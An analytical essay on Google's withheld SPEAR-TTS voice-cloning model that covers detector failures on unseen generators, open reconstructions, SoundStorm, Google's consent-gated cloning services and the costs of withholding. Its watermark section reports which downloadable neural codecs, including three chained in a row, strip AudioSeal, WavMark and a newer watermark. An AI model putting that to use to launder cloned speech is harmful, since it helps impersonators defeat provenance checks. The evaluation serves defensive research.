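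Even much stronger detectors perform poorly on speech from systems they weren't trained on. Hong and colleagues trained a leading design on the output of their three cloning systems. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same three systems and 24.84% on speech from eight others. The second test had only 326 clips, so the 24.84% figure is imprecise, but a thirtyfold rise is too large to be chance. The EER rose far less when the detector was tested on English benchmarks from 2021 instead of Mandarin speech, to 3.48% and 4.59%.

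Results on audio from social media are worse. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, gathered 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms. A detector of the same design as Hong's had an EER of 0.15% on a 2019 benchmark but 49.40% on this collection, which is no better than guessing. None of the other ten detectors they tried got below 40%. They then trained the first detector's design on eight datasets in turn, and the lowest EER was 27.65%. They labelled some clips as fake because the words were out of character for the speaker, so a few labels may be wrong, but only a great many wrong labels could explain error rates this high.

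Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, ran eight ready-made detectors on speech from ten generators, most of them from 2025, and got a similar best figure of 28.98%. Five of the eight were close to chance or worse. Oddly, the researchers added noise and compression only to the synthetic clips. White noise made the fakes easier for the best detector to find, perhaps because it set them apart from the clean real speech. MP3 compression made them harder to find, raising that detector's EER from 26.7% to 48.4%.

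There is a serious case for more optimism about detection. In *Teffic-Audio*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an equal error rate (EER) of 1.454% across 14 pooled public test sets. Their detector's design is fairly ordinary, and most of the gain came from how they trained it. They combined many datasets, balanced the different kinds of fake, and degraded the training clips with noise, echo, compression and dropouts. Without the degradation, the EER was 5.435%.

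These results are compatible with the poorer ones. The training data for Teffic-Audio included the official training portions of some benchmarks, although Lin and colleagues point out that many test portions use different generators and conditions. The 14 test sets did not include the social media collection or the VoxENES clips. Broad training evidently improves detection a lot for the kinds of fake that public datasets cover. It is much less clear how much it helps with a generator released last month, which is the case that matters most to someone trying to catch a fraud. Even at an EER of 1.454%, only about 41% of flags would be correct in the example with 100 fakes among 10,000 clips.

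### Watermarks

Kharitonov and colleagues mention audio watermarking as something to explore later. The developer of a speech system adds a signal that people can't hear but a matching detector can find, so detection doesn't have to rely on traces the generator happens to leave. Watermarking doesn't help detect speech from systems whose operators choose not to use it, and people can try to remove the watermark.

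Neural codecs, the kind of tool SPEAR-TTS uses to produce sound, are good at removing watermarks from speech. A codec keeps what it needs to rebuild convincing speech and discards the rest, which can include the watermark. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested two established watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, and a new one whose training included passing marked speech through two codecs, Mimi and SNAC. The table shows the percentage of watermarked clips each detector found when it was allowed to flag 1% of unmarked clips, so a score near 1 means the watermark is effectively gone.

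| What happened to the audio | AudioSeal | WavMark | New watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 100 | 100 | 87.2 |
| DAC codec | 100 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| EnCodec at 6 kbps | 62.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer codec | 2.2 | 2.2 | 62.6 |
| NanoCodec | 0.9 | 0.4 | 77.2 |
| Mimi codec | 1.3 | 0.2 | 83.6 |
| Three random neural codecs in a row | 1.8 | 0.1 | 21.9 |
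| Room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |

The AudioSeal and WavMark watermarks remain fully detectable after MP3 compression, which an innocent user might apply, but detection fails badly after compression with any of several neural codecs that anyone can download. The new watermark survives SpeechTokenizer and NanoCodec much better, though it was trained on neither, and listeners rated its sound about as highly as the original recordings. But it is somewhat less robust to ordinary handling, especially echo, and a determined person could still remove it most of the time by running the audio through three codecs in a row.

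## What Google withheld, and what others could still build

Google announced SPEAR-TTS ten months before its researchers explained why they would not release it. In the February 2023 preprint, Kharitonov and colleagues warned that people could use a voice-copying system to get past biometric identification and impersonate others. They called safeguards "crucial" but did not say whether they would release the models. They gave almost the same warning on the demo page, again without mentioning a release.

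The journal version, published that December, states the decision. Where the preprint had mentioned watermarking, Kharitonov and colleagues wrote that because of concerns about malicious use "we decided not to release checkpoints and training code for our models publicly". The journal dates the submission to April 2023 and the revision to July, so they may have decided well before December. Outsiders had noticed by September, when *WhisperSpeech* (2023), a post by the software company Collabora about its own speech system, called it unfortunate that Google had released neither the code nor the weights.

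Google had made a similar decision about AudioLM. In the October 2022 announcement, Borsos and colleagues described it as research and said they had "no plans to release it more broadly at this time". They also discussed the risk that people would mistake its speech for real speech, but did not give this as the reason for holding it back. Eight of the nine SPEAR-TTS researchers had also worked on AudioLM, so the team was probably already in the habit of keeping such models in-house.

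### What outsiders could get

The researchers withheld less than this might suggest.

| Part of the work | Available outside Google in 2023? |
|---|---|
| Design of both stages | Yes, in the paper |
| Training settings | Yes, in the paper |
| Speech datasets | Yes, from earlier public releases |
| Audio samples | Yes, on the demo page |
| Training code | No |
| Checkpoints | No |
| Detector | Design only |

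Kharitonov and colleagues published detailed settings, including the optimizer, the batch size, the dropout rates, the number of updates and the ranges they searched to find the best values. They describe the speaking stage (S2), which copies the voice, as a 12-layer Transformer with 12 attention heads per layer. Its dimensions imply fewer than 100 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. A competent team could write its own version from this description, but would still have to pay for the training.

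Google does not seem to have released the detector. Its researchers cited it as a safeguard for several systems without offering it to anyone, but it can't protect a bank or a social network that doesn't have a copy. The preprint describes the network, so outsiders could train a similar one. But they would need a lot of SPEAR-TTS speech, and the only public examples were the samples on the demo page.

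### Two reconstructions

Collabora began rebuilding the system within weeks of the preprint, in an open project first named spear-tts-pytorch and later WhisperSpeech. The early project page, Collabora's *SPEAR-TTS*, says the developers were not aiming for an exact copy. To save training time, they replaced Google's two token networks with models that anyone could download. They took the semantic tokens from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and the acoustic tokens from EnCodec, the codec that VALL-E also uses.

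On 3 April 2023, the developers reported a working speaking stage that "does not sound amazing". They blamed EnCodec, which in their own comparison of samples needed 6,000 bits per second to match Google's codec at 1,500. Ten days later, about two months after the preprint, they also had a preliminary reading stage (S1) and could turn text into speech with a word error rate of about 6%. They described both models as "far from perfect yet".

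Voice copying took longer. The download page for Collabora's *WhisperSpeech* lists a first example on 10 January 2024, eleven months after the preprint and one month after Google's researchers published their reason for withholding SPEAR-TTS. On 18 January, the developers added an easy way to try it and a sample in Winston Churchill's voice. The sample reproduced the static of the old radio recording, just as SPEAR-TTS copies the noise in a prompt. The developers reported that the system ran more than 12 times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card. By the end of the month, a small version could copy voices in French, even though its semantic tokens had been learned only from English and Polish.

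None of this shows that WhisperSpeech matched SPEAR-TTS. The 6% figure is a word error rate, while Google's 2.21% is a character error rate, and the test sentences were different. Collabora's project pages report no speaker similarity scores or listener ratings.

WhisperSpeech also doesn't show that a system can learn from as few transcripts as SPEAR-TTS did. It builds on Whisper, which was trained on about 600,000 hours of multilingual speech with transcripts, so it is a poor test of Google's claim that 15 minutes of transcribed speech is enough. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy an English voice.

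The developer lucidrains (2023) followed the paper more closely in *Spear-TTS*. The project began on 19 June 2023 under a permissive licence and covers only the reading stage. Its code includes pretraining with 60% of the tokens deleted, freezing chosen layers, backtranslation and beam search. Lucas Newman wrote the backtranslation code. The semantic tokens come from HuBERT, a public speech model, instead of w2v-BERT.

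The project offers code but no trained models or measurements of quality. A user would still have to supply the data, the computing power and a speaking stage. But it shows that withholding the training code gave little protection, since volunteers had written much of an equivalent by October 2023. Trained models are harder to replace because training takes so much computing power. Collabora relied on sponsors and on time at a German supercomputing centre.

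### SoundStorm, a much faster speaking stage

Google's researchers kept developing the system. In May 2023, *SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues) described a replacement for the speaking stage that produces acoustic tokens in parallel instead of one at a time.

SoundStorm starts with all the target's acoustic tokens hidden. It predicts the whole first codec level at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and predicts the rest again, finishing the level after 16 passes. It then fills in each of the other 11 levels in a single pass, so 27 passes produce the 18,000 tokens needed for 30 seconds of speech. SPEAR-TTS, with only three codec levels, would need 4,500 sequential steps for the same length of speech.

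On one TPU v4 chip, SoundStorm generated 30 seconds of audio in half a second, about a hundred times faster than the equivalent part of AudioLM. It also copied voices better, with a speaker similarity of 0.57 to 0.59, depending on the length of the clip, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 for AudioLM. Real speech passed through the codec scored only 0.63 to 0.66, so there was little room left for improvement. SPEAR-TTS had scored 0.56 with the same verification model, though in a different test.

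The researchers then paired SoundStorm with a reading stage similar to the one in SPEAR-TTS and trained both on about 100,000 hours of dialogue. Given a script and a short recording of the speakers, the combined system produced a 30-second conversation in two seconds. A speech recogniser had transcribed all the dialogue, so the training no longer relied on minimal supervision.

In the June announcement of *SoundStorm*, Borsos and Tagliasacchi (2023) argued that the new model would be "unlikely to introduce additional risks" beyond those already discussed for AudioLM and SPEAR-TTS, because it was one component of a larger system and the AudioLM detector still recognised its speech. The SoundStorm paper gives the detector's accuracy as 98.5%, compared with 82.5% for SPEAR-TTS. SoundStorm and AudioLM both use a 12-level codec, which supports the suspicion that the three-level codec in SPEAR-TTS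 made its speech harder for the detector to recognise.

The argument is reasonable about the kinds of risk but weak about their size. Impersonation was already on the list, but a system that can produce half a minute of speech in two seconds is much better suited to live phone calls than a slower system is. Each fake also takes less computing. Borsos and Tagliasacchi present the lower computing needs as a benefit because they would let more researchers work on audio generation. They would also help anyone misusing a rebuilt version, and lucidrains was writing the SPEAR-TTS reading stage specifically to go with SoundStorm.

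### Voice copying as a Google service

Borsos and Tagliasacchi also mentioned "potential product usage", and Google later offered voice copying to customers. Whether or not these services share any parts with SPEAR-TTS, they do the same job under different controls.

One is Instant Custom Voice, part of Google's Chirp 3 speech service. Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* documentation from 2025 says access is restricted and customers must request it. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* guide, as of December 2025, lists the feature as a private preview and sets out the procedure. The customer provides up to ten seconds of the voice to copy and a second recording in which the speaker reads a statement that customers can't reword. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives Google permission to make a synthetic model of it.

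Google's software then returns a key, a string of text that represents the voice. The customer stores the key and sends it with each new piece of text. The customer needs the consent recording only once, to create the key, and several devices can use the same key at the same time. The guide doesn't explain how Google checks that both recordings are of the same person, and it doesn't mention a watermark.

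A customer could try to fake the consent statement with another cloning tool, and might well succeed, since the clones that Hong and colleagues made often passed a strict voice check. But a person who can fake the statement already has a way to copy the voice and gains little from Google's. The check is more useful against customers who have a recording of someone but no other cloning tool.

By September 2026, Google was offering voice copying more widely. Its Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models can copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Developers can use the models through Google AI Studio and the Gemini API (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*). They can choose between a lasting voice ID and a key they keep themselves, according to Google's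 *Voice replication* guide.

Google had also adopted watermarking by then. Its April 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, says that all audio from that model carries a watermark called SynthID. Google probably still used the watermark in the 3.8 models five months later, but the announcement covers only 3.1.

So Google's position in 2026 was that it could offer voice copying responsibly as long as it ran the models itself. This is consistent with withholding the SPEAR-TTS checkpoints. A company that runs the model itself can refuse a customer, ask for consent and add a watermark. Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint can skip these safeguards, and the company can't take the checkpoint back. Keeping the models private also protects a future product, though Kharitonov and colleagues gave only misuse as their reason.

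### How much misuse withholding could prevent

The best argument for withholding the checkpoints is that it makes misuse harder and delays it. A fraudster with modest technical skills could have used them in 2023 to copy English voices from three seconds of audio. Without them, the same person would have needed machine-learning expertise and a lot of computing power, or another tool. Even a delay can help if banks use the time to move away from voice logins.

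Once one group rebuilds a withheld system and releases it, nobody else has to repeat the work. After Collabora trained WhisperSpeech and put the models online, users needed neither expertise nor a supercomputer. Collabora's download page doesn't mention a consent check or a watermark. Judging by WhisperSpeech, Google's decision delayed public access to a system of this kind by about eleven months. The delay may have been longer for copies as good as Google's, since nobody had shown that WhisperSpeech was that good.

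Google's decision may even have encouraged the open version, since Collabora gives the missing code and weights as its reason for building it. But Collabora also wanted a system that businesses could use without licensing problems, so it might have gone ahead anyway. A release by Google would have made the stronger model available sooner.

Keeping the SPEAR-TTS checkpoints private may once have offered some protection, but by 2026 it would do very little to stop a determined impersonator. Anyone could download the three cloning systems that Hong and colleagues used. They used 20 minutes of speech per person, which is much harder to get than the three seconds SPEAR-TTS needs, but there are hours of recordings of many public figures online.

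### What withholding cost researchers

Outside researchers couldn't test SPEAR-TTS on noisy prompts, unfamiliar accents or real voice logins. They also couldn't generate the thousands of clips they would need to train a detector to recognize its speech. This is a substantial drawback, because detectors often do badly on speech from systems they weren't trained on.

Kharitonov and colleagues had the same problem with VALL-E, which they could judge only from its demo page. They could compare SPEAR-TTS with FastSpeech2-LR much more thoroughly because that system's developers had shared their checkpoints. Kharitonov and colleagues thank Aidan Pine for helping to get the checkpoints running.

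Google could have met much of this need without publishing the checkpoints. Releasing a large collection of SPEAR-TTS clips would have let others train detectors without letting them copy new voices. The researchers could also have shared the models with selected laboratories, since they ruled out only a public release. Sharing the detector would have been riskier, because forgers could adjust their audio until it passed. Even so, the reasons for withholding the checkpoints don't justify withholding every useful output of the models.

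### What withholding cost the intended users

According to the preprint, SPEAR-TTS could help speakers of languages and dialects without good text-to-speech, and people with speech impairments who could use old recordings of their own voice to talk again.

For the first group, the English checkpoints would have been of limited use, because both stages had been trained only on English speech. Training code would have helped them more. It would also have been less useful to a fraudster than a finished English model, because the fraudster would still have had to train one. The case for withholding the code is therefore weaker than the case for withholding the checkpoints, particularly as the paper had already explained the method in detail. Google's later service did not meet the first group's needs either. The Chirp 3 guide provides its consent statement in 25 languages, all widely spoken.

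People who have lost their voice would have benefited more from a release. SPEAR-TTS could have copied their voice from a three-second clip of an old video, and English speakers could have used the checkpoints without modifying them. A controlled service can in principle offer the same thing more safely, but the rules for Chirp 3 require the speaker to read the consent statement aloud and record it in the same surroundings as the voice sample. Someone who can no longer speak can't do that, even if they have old recordings.
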